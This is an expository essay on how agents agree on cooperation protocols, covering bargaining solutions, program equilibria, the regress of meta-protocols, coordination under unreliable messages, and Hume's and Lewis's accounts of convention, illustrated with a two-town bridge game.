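# Agreeing on a cooperation protocol: bargaining, fallbacks and the regress of meta-protocols

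## Cooperation protocols and why agents disagree about them

A cooperation protocol is a rule that specifies what each agent does in a joint undertaking, and therefore how the agents divide the gains from cooperating. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Usually more than one protocol would leave all of them better off than acting alone, and the protocols differ in who gets the larger share. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) defines a two-person bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way".

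Agents who all want to cooperate can still disagree over the terms. They could negotiate, but a negotiation also needs rules, such as who makes the first offer and what happens when time runs out. Those rules favour some agents over others, and choosing them looks like another negotiation. Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to stop this regress. Judging their proposals requires a few tools from game theory, and one small example can introduce nearly all of those tools.

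### Two towns and a bridge

Two towns on opposite banks of a river want a bridge. Site A is more convenient for one town and site B for the other, but both towns prefer either site to having no bridge. Each town has to build its own approach road, and they start at the same time without knowing which site the other has chosen. The towns get their bridge only if both roads lead to the same site; otherwise both roads are useless.

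The towns are agent 1 and agent 2, and the two plans are protocol A and protocol B. In each cell below, agent 1's payoff comes first.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each number measures how much an agent values an outcome, on that agent's own scale. By convention, an agent values a lottery at its average payoff, so a 50% chance of 3 and a 50% chance of 0 is worth 1.5.

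A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents playing A is an equilibrium. Agent 2 would prefer that both play B, but if it switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. Both playing B is also an equilibrium, with the agents' roles reversed. If both agents expect the same protocol, each does best by following it, but the payoffs in the table don't determine which protocol they should expect.

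That much is true of any coordination game. Suppose both sites gave each town a payoff of 2.5. The towns would still have to match, but neither would care where, and if one announced "we're going to A" the other would follow. This is pure coordination, and the usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. The bridge game is coordination with conflicting interests, which game theorists call the "battle of the sexes", after a story Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957. In such a game an announcement is suspect, because each agent would like to announce its own favourite and have the other give way.

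Skill doesn't obviously help agents agree. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and go to war if both insist on annexing it. Each parliament hands the decision to a commission of experts. War is still possible, because the commissions may fail to settle on the same equilibrium. Each can play well given what it expects of the other, but their expectations can conflict.

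### What happens if nobody gives way

The bridge game has a third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. Let q be the probability that agent 2 plays A. Agent 1 then expects 3q from playing A and 2(1 − q) from playing B. It will randomise only if these are equal, so q = 2/5 and agent 2 plays B, its favourite, with probability 3/5. By the same reasoning, agent 1 plays A with probability 3/5.

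They meet at A with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and at B with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25. The total is 48%, so 52% of the time there is no bridge. Each agent's expected payoff is 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2.

This is a bad result, because an agent that let the other have its favourite would get 2. But the mixed equilibrium still deserves attention because it is the only one in which both agents follow the same rule ("play your favourite with probability 3/5"). If two agents reason alike and nothing outside the game tells them apart, it is hard to see how their reasoning could lead them to A rather than B.

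The towns would do much better if both watched the same fair coin and built at A on heads and at B on tails. They would always match, and each would expect 2.5. The improvement comes entirely from sharing the coin. In the mixed equilibrium each town in effect tosses its own coin, and they choose different sites 52% of the time. But the towns first have to agree to use the shared coin, and to use a fair one rather than one that lands on heads two times in three.

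### The set of possible deals

Shared lotteries give the agents more options than A and B. The feasible set is the set of all payoff pairs they can reach together, including by lottery. In the bridge game, it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 3). As Nash explained, such a set has no dents or gaps because a lottery between two outcomes can reach any point on the straight line between them.

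At most points in the triangle, such as (1.2, 1.2), both agents could do better. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible payoff pairs at which neither agent can gain without a loss to the other. Here it is the edge from (3, 2) to (2, 3), where the payoffs sum to 5. Moving from the interior of the triangle to a suitable point on this edge helps both agents, while moving along the edge helps one at the other's expense. The agents disagree about which point on the edge a protocol should select, and this disagreement may keep them from reaching the edge at all.

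The fallback, or disagreement point, is the outcome if the agents reach no agreement. In the bridge game it is (0, 0), the result when the agents build towards different places. This choice is partly a modelling decision. The lecture notes *Bargaining* set the fallback at what each player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. If agent 1 builds towards A with probability 2/5, it expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 when agent 2 goes to A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 when agent 2 goes to B. By that convention the fallback is (1.2, 1.2), the same as the expected payoffs in the mixed equilibrium. The right choice of fallback depends on what the agents would actually do if the talks broke down.

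Another point in the triangle pairs the least that agent 1 gets anywhere on the frontier with the least that agent 2 gets anywhere on the frontier. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this point the Pareto meet minimum, following earlier work by the economist Matthew Rabin. In the bridge game, each agent's worst efficient outcome is a payoff of 2 under the other's favourite protocol, so the Pareto meet minimum is (2, 2).

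This outcome is not efficient. One way to produce it is to toss the fair coin between A and B with probability 4/5 and have no deal with probability 1/5, which gives each agent an expected payoff of 4/5 × 2.5 = 2. Both agents would do better with the plain coin toss. The outcome is useful as a floor, because an agent that holds out for more than 2 is asking for more than its worst efficient deal, and one that ends up with less than 2 would have done better by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, agents can secure this floor without first settling who gets the better deal.

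### Rules for picking a point

Economists have a standard way to pick one point on the frontier. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes any feasible set and any fallback and returns one feasible payoff pair. Write x₁ and x₂ for the payoffs the agents receive and d₁ and d₂ for their fallback payoffs. The Nash solution picks the feasible point, at least as good as the fallback for both agents, that maximises the product of their gains:

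(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

The main rival comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Let e₁ be the most agent 1 could get from any feasible deal that leaves agent 2 no worse off than its fallback, and define e₂ likewise. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the point on the frontier where both agents obtain the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

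(x₁ − d₁) / (e₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (e₂ − d₂)

In the bridge game, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both a fair coin flip between the two protocols. The product of gains is 6 at either protocol and 6.25 at (2.5, 2.5), the coin flip's expected payoffs, so the flip is the Nash solution. It is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it gives each agent the same fraction, five sixths, of the most that agent could get, which is 3. Neither rule depends on comparing one agent's units with the other's, so doubling all of agent 2's payoffs would not change the lottery that either rule selects.

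A small change makes the two rules disagree. Suppose agent 1's road leads past a quarry, so it is worth 1 to agent 1 even without a bridge. The fallback is now (1, 0), and the frontier is unchanged. The Nash product becomes (x₁ − 1) × x₂, which is greatest along the edge at (3, 2), so Nash's rule picks protocol A with certainty. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (2.6, 2.4), a lottery that picks A 60% of the time. Agent 1 gains from its better fallback under both rules, but much more under Nash's, so agent 1 now has a reason to prefer Nash's rule and agent 2 has a reason to prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky.

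Agents may not be able to work out which rule is correct, because the two rules rest on slightly different axioms, the conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) explains that both solutions are efficient, treat agents alike when the problem is symmetric, and are unaffected by changes of scale. They differ in one condition. Nash required that removing options nobody was going to choose should leave the choice unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required monotonicity, meaning that neither agent should lose if the feasible set grows while the best each could hope for stays the same.

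Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* gives an example in which the choice of rule changes the outcome. Two agents divide one unit, each gets nothing if they fail to agree, and agent 1 can never receive more than 3/4. Without the cap, both rules would give each agent half. Nash's rule still does, since the cap only removes deals the agents wouldn't have made. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives agent 1 only 3/7 and agent 2 the other 4/7, because the cap lowers the most that agent 1 could get. Both answers seem defensible, so a negotiator who stands to gain from one of them will find it easy to defend.

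Negotiators rarely apply common sense impartially. Nalebuff (2019) describes a real negotiation between a small firm and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients more cheaply, which would save $5 million, and the two had to decide how to split the savings. Nalebuff observes that when two ways of looking at a division lead to different results, each side picks the one that favours it, and the same goes for choosing axioms.

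### Programs that read each other

So far the agents have chosen without seeing what the other was about to do. Computer programs, unlike towns, can read each other. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other programs as input and then outputs an action in the underlying game. The players need a common programming language, but DiGiovanni and colleagues cite the choice of language as a case of pure coordination.

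The classic use is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In ordinary play the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. The idea is older. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in four works, the earliest by Preston McAfee in 1984.

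If both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects, so the deviating player gets at most the payoff of mutual defection, which is less than that of mutual cooperation. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once.

Tennenholtz then extends this approach to every finite game. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to, some set of copy-matching programs achieves those payoffs in equilibrium. In the bridge game, protocol A, protocol B and even the poor mixed equilibrium at (1.2, 1.2) all qualify. Agents that can read each other's code can therefore enforce any of these outcomes, but this transparency doesn't settle which one to enforce.

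Now suppose the agents write their programs separately. Agent 1 submits a program that plays A if the other text is identical and otherwise punishes, as in Tennenholtz's construction, by holding the other player to the lowest payoff it can. Agent 2 submits the same program with B in place of A. Each program would cooperate with a copy of itself, but the texts differ, so both punish. This punishment requires agent 1's program to play A with probability 3/5 and agent 2's program to play B with probability 3/5. These are the mixed equilibrium probabilities, so the agents match 48% of the time and expect 1.2 each, just as they would if neither program could read the other. If each program instead responds to a mismatch by playing its author's favourite, they get (0, 0).

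Part of the trouble is that the test is crude. A stray space would also make the texts differ, even if both agents had chosen A. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Some programs are less strict. Those in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), for example, search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, so a stray space doesn't matter. But agents who want different protocols still have a substantive disagreement.

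DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which the programs don't depend on copies. Two AI assistants have to find a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing. Each principal suspects that the other has submitted a program that demands its own best slot but gives way to an opponent whose code is simply "always my slot". The best reply to such a program is to submit "always my slot". Both principals reason this way and submit that code, so the meeting never happens, although slot 3 was available and would have given each of them its Pareto meet minimum.

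## The regress argument, premise by premise

The two AI assistants in the scheduling example lost their meeting because nobody had settled beforehand how to choose a slot. The obvious remedy is for their principals to agree first on a meta-protocol, which is a procedure for choosing among cooperation protocols. According to the regress argument, that remedy needs the same remedy again:

1. Agents who disagree over the protocol can't cooperate until they settle the disagreement, and settling it takes a procedure.
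2. A procedure settles a disagreement only if all the parties accept it.
3. To accept a procedure, the parties must have agreed earlier to use it.
4. That earlier agreement needs a procedure of its own.
5. Nobody can complete an endless chain of earlier agreements.

It follows that agents who disagree over the protocol never cooperate. But people settle such disagreements every day, so at least one premise must be false. Premise 4 is an obvious candidate. It requires a procedure even for an agreement nobody disputes, and the words "of its own" rule out a procedure that approves its own adoption.

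The best-known statement of the problem comes from Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, a book about how free individuals would choose a constitution. They argue that people can't judge whether to hand an activity over to the group until they know how the group will decide: by simple majority, by full consensus, or through a ruling class. But the group also has to choose its decision rule, and it could make that choice under any of several rules. They write, "We confront a problem of infinite regression here." To stop the regress, they require unanimity at the ultimate, constitutional level.

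Plott (1972), in *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process*, asks how one finds "a rule to use in determining a rule" and says the answer depends on why one is asking. One might want to justify a group's decisions, advise somebody on which rule to support, or predict which rules a group will agree on. The distinction matters here because the five premises conflate regresses about authority, stakes and knowledge, and not all of these threaten cooperation.

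### Who authorised the rule?

A majority vote binds the minority because the group adopted majority rule, but something must also have authorised the vote that adopted that rule. Unanimity looks like a natural place for this regress to stop, because if all the members want something within their power, they will do it under any rule.

An essay in Liberty Matters (2015) questions even this, asking how people could vote on a matter unless it was already something they may legitimately vote on. Rae (1975) concludes that consensual decision is "logically unattainable". The bridge game suggests one reason, since a town that vetoes both sites leaves the other town without a bridge, and the other town did not consent to that. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, add that a group's members may unanimously oppose using unanimity rule.

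Two towns can still meet at site A and build a bridge under a rule that nobody authorised. The authority regress is a problem for someone who has to justify the result to the town that lost out.

### Choosing the rule chooses the winner

The regress of stakes is more serious. Suppose the towns consider two procedures, "agent 1 picks the site" and "agent 2 picks the site". Both towns can see which site each procedure leads to, so choosing between the procedures is the bridge game again, with the same payoffs. If the towns then look for a procedure to choose between these two, they face the same game again.

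Lotteries don't remove the conflict. Any procedure that is certain to produce a deal, however many levels of rules it contains, sets some probability of ending at A. Agent 1 wants that probability as high as possible and agent 2 wants it as low as possible, so moving up a level doesn't resolve their disagreement.

Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity requirement leaves plenty of room for this conflict. In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they observe that under unanimity each voter has a monopoly on their own consent, which is essential to any agreement, and can try to extract the entire gain in return for it. Bargaining would reward "stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness", and in a large group its costs might approach infinity.

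For ordinary decisions they therefore expect people to settle for less than unanimity. Each person weighs the expected harm from other people's decisions, which falls as the rule requires more people to agree, against the time and effort of reaching decisions, which rise. The best rule for that person minimises the sum. Somebody who fears confiscation will want a threshold closer to unanimity than somebody with little to lose, so the group is back to arguing about the rule.

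If anything rescues the scheme, it is uncertainty about the future. A constitution covers many decisions, and people may accept a rule that will sometimes work against them if they expect to gain from it overall. The less they can foresee whom a rule will favour, the less reason they have to fight over it. For example, two towns that expect to build many bridges might well agree on a general rule for choosing sites before surveying any of them. This won't work if they have only one bridge to build and have already surveyed the sites.

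### Messages that may not arrive

Agents with no conflict can still face a regress if each must be sure that the other has accepted the plan. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army sit on hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

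General 1 sends a message to attack at dawn. General 2 receives it, but general 1 doesn't know that, so general 2 sends a confirmation. Now general 2 doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so general 1 has to confirm the confirmation.

No number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some exchanges end in an attack, and take the shortest one. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then also attack either way, because a correct protocol never sends one division in alone. So the exchange would have ended in an attack without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest. The only way to avoid the contradiction is for the generals to attack without exchanging any messages, but the problem assumes they have no initial plan to attack, as *A computer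 scientist looks at game theory* points out. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the theorem that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the failure in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove that the generals can attack only when the attack is common knowledge, and that where messages may be lost, communication can't create any common knowledge that wouldn't have arisen without it.

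The generals require certainty. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) replaces certainty with expected payoffs, and coordination still breaks down. Two players each choose whether to wait or to go. On ordinary days they do well if both wait, and on special days, which are less common, they do well if both go. A player who goes alone always loses L, where L is larger than M and both are positive. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

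| | Ordinary day | Special day |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wait** | M, M | 0, 0 |
| **Both go** | 0, 0 | M, M |
| **Only player 1 goes** | −L, 0 | −L, 0 |
| **Only player 2 goes** | 0, −L | 0, −L |

Only player 1 learns what kind of day it is. On a special day, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it, and the computers go on confirming each other's confirmations until a message gets lost. Each message has the same small chance of getting lost. If that chance is 1%, the computers send 100 messages on average. Each player sees how many messages their own computer sent.

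Suppose player 1 waits on ordinary days. A player 2 who has received nothing will also wait, because the day is probably ordinary. If player 1 knows the day is special but has received no confirmation, either the first message got lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). Given that no confirmation came, the first case has a probability of 50.25%, and in that case player 2 waits. With M = 2 and L = 3, going is worth at most 2 × 0.4975 − 3 × 0.5025, or about −0.51, while waiting is worth 0, so player 1 waits. The same reasoning then applies to a player 2 whose own confirmation has gone unanswered, and to each further confirmation in turn. The only equilibrium in which player 1 waits on ordinary days therefore has both players waiting on special days too, even after hundreds of messages.

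Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and few people would behave this way. Strzalecki treats it as a leading illustration of people's failure to carry inductive reasoning to its logical conclusion. But the result isn't specific to the original set-up. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic message timing and to more than two players, and suggests that it may still hold when the players can choose whether to communicate.

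But the breakdown depends heavily on the confirmations. Suppose player 1's computer sends a single message on special days and player 2's computer never replies. Then there is an equilibrium in which player 1 goes on every special day and player 2 goes whenever the message arrives. With the same numbers, going is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95 to player 1. The players do almost as well as they would with a perfect line, even though they have no common knowledge.

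The towns need even less. Agent 1 is willing to build at A if it believes agent 2 will build there with probability at least 2/5, and agent 2 is willing if it believes agent 1 will with probability at least 3/5. If they had already settled on A, one fairly reliable letter would be enough. The knowledge regress is therefore a serious obstacle for agents who must never act alone, but a much smaller one for agents who can accept a small risk of doing so.

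### When an endless chain is harmless

An infinite series isn't objectionable in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example that every natural number has a successor, which worries hardly anyone. It compares this with a regress in which every event is caused by an earlier event. That regress has the same structure but is a problem, because there is good evidence that time began a finite time ago. Infinitely many events could fit into two minutes if each gap were half as long as the next, but time may not divide that finely. Agreements are also events, and negotiators can't reach them arbitrarily fast, so premise 5 looks safe if every agreement needs an earlier one.

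A regress of agreements may not require infinitely many acts of agreeing. If both towns are going to follow a coin toss, then they also accept the coin toss, accept accepting it, and so on. These infinitely many truths describe one state of affairs, and nobody had to bring them about one at a time. Common knowledge can arise in the same way. Halpern and Moses mention two everyday sources of it: belonging to a community, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and being present together at an event. Two generals who shake hands on a plan in the same tent gain every level of common knowledge at once. Two towns whose mayors meet in one room can do the same, although meeting doesn't determine which site they should agree on.

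Philosophers have also studied a regress that a single agent can face. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people make any decision in some way, that choosing the way is a further decision, and that in daily life everyone stops somewhere. The puzzle is why stopping is rational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses someone deciding how much to save for retirement, who might first decide how to deliberate about it, and before that how to choose a method of deliberation. Each extra level takes more thought, and the benefits soon shrink.

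This is a good reason for one person to stop deliberating, but it doesn't transfer well to two. A saver who stops can pick a sum. If both towns stop and one builds at A while the other builds at B, they still have no bridge, even though neither has wasted any thought.

Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* offers a closer parallel, because its regress depends on whether the agent accepts each norm. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might follow a second-order norm, such as "act on the theory you find most probable". But they may doubt that norm too, and any norm for handling that doubt. If norms bind only those who accept them, an ideal reasoner with some doubt at every level is never permitted to do anything.

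The doubts may converge, and Trammell (2021) shows that they do under certain conditions. Roughly, the norms at each level have to score the options on a shared numerical scale, and each norm has to compromise by giving an option a score strictly between the lowest and highest it received one level down. Tarsney objects that some widely discussed norms don't compromise, including the norm of acting on the most probable theory. Tarsney's own solution is that at least one norm binds people whether or not they believe it. The norm Tarsney proposes is to choose the option with the highest expected value, given one's uncertainty about what is valuable. Tarsney counts Lin as defending a different version of this view, based on "adaptive rationality", roughly the idea that a way of deciding can be rational because it suits the agent's circumstances.

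Premise 2 resembles the claim that Tarsney rejects, but rejecting it helps the towns less. Even if reason requires both towns to follow a fair coin, a town that doesn't recognise this will still build at its own favourite site. An outsider may be able to use the norm to judge which town was at fault, but the towns get a bridge only if both act on it.

### Simple preferences can still conflict

Abramowitz and Mattei call the fear of infinite regress unfounded. People do have preferences over rules, and over rules for choosing rules, but Abramowitz and Mattei claim that these preferences will be "bounded in complexity" and will fit together. For instance, they find it implausible that someone would insist on a voting rule that always elects an option able to beat every other head to head, but also insist that the group choose that rule by a points system and choose the points system by plurality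 vote.

In the model, an agent can accept a decision because of its outcome or because of the rule behind it. For example, if two of three friends prefer one restaurant and the third prefers another but is content to go along with the majority, all three accept the result. The first two accept it because they get the restaurant they prefer, while the third accepts it because the majority chose it.

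They get a more surprising result for groups that vote on their own voting threshold. Suppose each member has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose members also accept a decision if they like the outcome or if their favourite threshold would have produced the same outcome. Then the group can always vote under the current rule on whether to adopt the next higher threshold, and everybody will accept the result. If the proposal fails, members who favour the current threshold or a higher one accept this because their own rule would also have rejected it, and the rest didn't want a higher threshold. If it passes, members who favour the current threshold or a lower one accept this because their own rule would also have passed it, and the rest wanted a higher threshold.

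The reply is much weaker against the regress of stakes. At every level, Agent 1 supports whatever rule leads to A, and Agent 2 supports whatever rule leads to B. These preferences are simple and coherent, but they conflict at every level. Abramowitz and Mattei call agents who care only about outcomes pure consequentialists. They note that if each such agent accepts only the outcome it voted for, everyone can accept a decision only when the vote was unanimous.

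The towns are a little more flexible, since each prefers the other's site to no bridge at all, and the dispute ends as soon as one of them gives way. But each wants the other to give way, and the model doesn't cover what happens when somebody rejects a decision. So bounded preferences address the worry that rules about rules would become too complicated to handle, but they help settle a conflict only if some of the agents care how the decision is made, as the third friend does.

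### Which premise each solution denies

- **Conventions:** David Hume and David Lewis deny premise 3, because they think people can come to expect the same behaviour of each other without an earlier agreement.
- **Talk before play:** This denies premise 2, since messages that bind nobody can change what the agents expect even if no one has accepted any rules for the conversation.
- **Committees and bandwagons:** These put pressure on premise 1, because a dispute can end without a decisive procedure when one side tires of holding out or follows a rival that has already moved.
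- **Lotteries:** Their defenders deny premise 4, on the grounds that a fair coin treats the agents alike and leaves them nothing further to settle.
- **Bargaining over bargaining solutions:** Here premise 5 is the target, because if the chain converges, the agents can adopt its limit without negotiating every step.
- **Rules that choose themselves:** These deny premise 4, since the procedure for adopting such a rule can be the rule itself.
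- **Proof-based programs:** These deny premise 3, because each program can make its cooperation conditional on the other's, with neither agreement coming first.
- **Fallbacks:** A fallback is an exception to premise 2, because it takes effect whether or not anybody has accepted it.
- **Renegotiation:** This denies premise 1, because agents can improve on a failed negotiation without first settling which of them gets the better deal.

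## Hume and Lewis on conventions that need no prior agreement

Premise 3 of the regress argument is that people can accept a procedure only if they agreed earlier to use it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held something close to this about voting in *The Social Contract* (1762), in the chapter *That We Must Always Go Back to a First Convention*. He asks what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. The hundred can't appeal to majority rule, because that rule is itself a convention and "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least". Rousseau holds that after that first contract, a majority vote binds everyone. Buchanan and Tullock later stopped the regress at much the same point.

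In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume argues that an original contract can't explain why people must obey their governments today. He grants that the earliest human groups must have formed by consent, since people are roughly equal in strength and one person can't subdue a multitude. But that agreement is too old to bind anybody now, and almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Nor do people consent to a government just by staying where they are, any more than someone carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

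Hume's philosophical objection is to the claim that people ought to obey the government because they promised to. That claim needs a reason to keep promises, and Hume's is that commerce would have no security if people broke them. But people also couldn't live together without laws and magistrates. That is a reason to obey whether or not anybody promised, so the promise adds a step to the argument without strengthening it.

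Hume had gone further in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Book 3, 1740). In the section *Of the obligation of promises*, he asks what mental act a promise involves. He rules out a resolution to act, because a resolution never obliges anyone, and a desire to act, because people can promise things they would hate to do. He also rules out willing the action, because a promise concerns the future and the will moves only present actions. That leaves willing the obligation itself, which Hume finds absurd. A new obligation has to come from some new relation between things, and here the only new thing is the act of will, whose object is the obligation. The will therefore has no object except its own act, and "must return upon itself in infinitum".

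Hume concludes that promises are a human invention. People who had learned how much they lose without mutual trust settled on a form of words for promising, and anyone who uses those words and then doesn't keep the promise loses the trust of others.

If this is right, cooperation can't begin with an agreement, because two people can exchange promises only where the practice of promising already exists, and they can't have created that practice by promising to have it. So if cooperation starts at all, something else must start it. Agreements may still come early. Hume allows that the founders of the first government would naturally have chosen magistrates and promised to obey them, but only because promises were already in use.

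### Two rowers and an empty city

Hume proposes convention as the starting point. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, another section of the *Treatise*, he describes it as a "general sense of common interest" that people express to one another. Each person sees that they benefit from leaving other people's goods alone as long as others do the same. Each knows that the others see this too, so they all hold back. People learn the convention gradually, from what goes wrong when somebody breaks it. In the same way, two men in a rowing boat pull together without having promised each other anything. Hume thinks languages and money arose like this as well.

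Hume's rowers can cooperate much more easily than the two farmers in the section on promises, whose corn ripens on different days. Both farmers would gain by helping with both harvests, but once the first harvest is in, its owner has nothing more to gain by returning the favour. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their crops. A promise is useful to the farmers because breaking it carries a penalty. The rowers don't need one because a rower who stops pulling gains nothing.

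Once both towns expect the bridge at site A, they are like Hume's rowers. Before that, the comparison fits less well, because the towns disagree about the site and the rowers don't seem to disagree about anything.

Hume saw that the common interest leaves such details open. In the *Treatise*'s next section, Hume points out that a rule of stable possession is useless until people know who owns what. They can't give each thing to whoever would use it best, because everybody would judge that question in their own favour and the quarrel would start again. Hume thinks it will occur to them that everyone should keep what they have now. This rule suits those who start with the most, but it has the great merit that everybody thinks of it. Hume suspects that people settle on such rules only partly because the rules serve the public, and mainly through the imagination, which readily connects people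 with the things they already hold.

Sometimes the imagination gives no clear answer. Hume tells of two Greek colonies that heard of a deserted city nearby and each sent a messenger to claim it. The messengers raced for the gates, and the slower one, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear and fixed it in the gates before the other arrived. Philosophers disputed which colony owned the city, and Hume thought the dispute impossible to decide. "Of the Original Contract" gives a political example. If the emperor Tiberius had died without naming an heir, Germanicus could have claimed the succession by adoption and Drusus by blood, and Roman practice gave some support to both claims.

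The towns could easily end up like the colonies. If a ferry already lands at A and nothing distinguishes B, both towns may think of A. If the ferry lands at A but the main road ends at B, one town could reasonably favour A and the other B.

### Lewis's definition

In 1921 Bertrand Russell raised the problem of how people without a language could agree on one. Russell found it hard to imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting and agreeing to call a cow a cow. W. V. Quine later asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts that some philosophers took this problem to show that language doesn't rest on convention. Quine had also found a related regress in logic. People can lay down only finitely many rules, and they need logic to work out what those rules imply, so they can't have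 created logic by laying down rules.

David Lewis responded by defining convention without any mention of agreement. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis considers a population whose members face the same kind of situation again and again. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if the following conditions hold every time, and if it is common knowledge among them that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
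2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, to which everyone would prefer general conformity if at least all but one conformed to it.

Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

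Suppose the two towns have built many bridges together, always at A, and each expects the next one to go there too. Clauses 1 and 2 then hold. Clause 4 holds because if either town builds at A, both towns want the other to build there as well. Clause 5 holds because the same reasoning would work for B.

Clause 3 is doubtful because agent 1 ranks A above B and agent 2 ranks B above A, so their preferences are only approximately the same. Each gains 1 from getting its favourite site rather than the other, and at least 2 from choosing the same site as the other agent rather than a different one, which may be close enough. If the payoffs were (10, 1) at A and (1, 10) at B, it would be hard to call their preferences approximately the same. But even then neither agent would abandon A unilaterally, so an established convention can survive a lot of conflict between preferences.

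The economist Robert Sugden argues that Lewis's definition excludes some genuine conventions. Suppose two people want the same object, and fighting each other would be worse for both than giving way. They might both follow the rule that whoever has the object fights for it and the other gives way. Neither gains by being the only one to break this rule, so it can sustain itself. But each would prefer an opponent who always gave way, which violates clause 4. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf both propose theories without that clause, and Vanderschraaf thinks dropping it brings the account closer to Hume's.

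Clause 5 makes conventions arbitrary and requires people to know that they could have done otherwise. Tyler Burge objects to the knowledge requirement. An isolated society might believe, for religious reasons, that its language is the only possible one, and Burge thinks its language would still be conventional. The objection bears on the regress because people who can't conceive of an alternative have nothing to negotiate about, whereas the towns can conceive of alternatives.

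### Common knowledge without an infinite task

Lewis's definition requires common knowledge, and finite minds can't hold its infinitely many levels of belief one by one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that Lewis first replaces beliefs with reasons to believe. On one reading, people have reason to believe whatever follows from their evidence by standards of reasoning they accept, including many things they never think about. Someone who knows how to add, for example, has reason to believe infinitely many sums. People can therefore have an infinite series of reasons without doing an infinite amount of thinking.

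Lewis's second move is to generate the series from a finite set of conditions. It starts from a publicly visible fact, which Lewis calls the basis. For the towns this could be the row of bridges already standing at A. One fact "indicates" another to a person if having reason to believe the first would thereby give that person reason to believe the second. Lewis requires that:

- everyone has reason to believe that the basis holds;
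- the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe it holds;
- the basis indicates to everyone the conclusion in question, here that both towns will build the next bridge at A.

Lewis also assumes that the people involved share background information and standards of reasoning, and know that they do.

Each level then follows from the one before. Agent 1 sees the bridges and has reason to believe that the next one will go to A. It also has reason to believe that agent 2 sees them and reasons the same way, so it has reason to believe that agent 2 has reason to expect A. Agent 2 can reason the same way about agent 1. Each agent can also work out that the other can do this, which gives a third level. Repeating this step gives every later level, though the agents can stop reasoning at any point.

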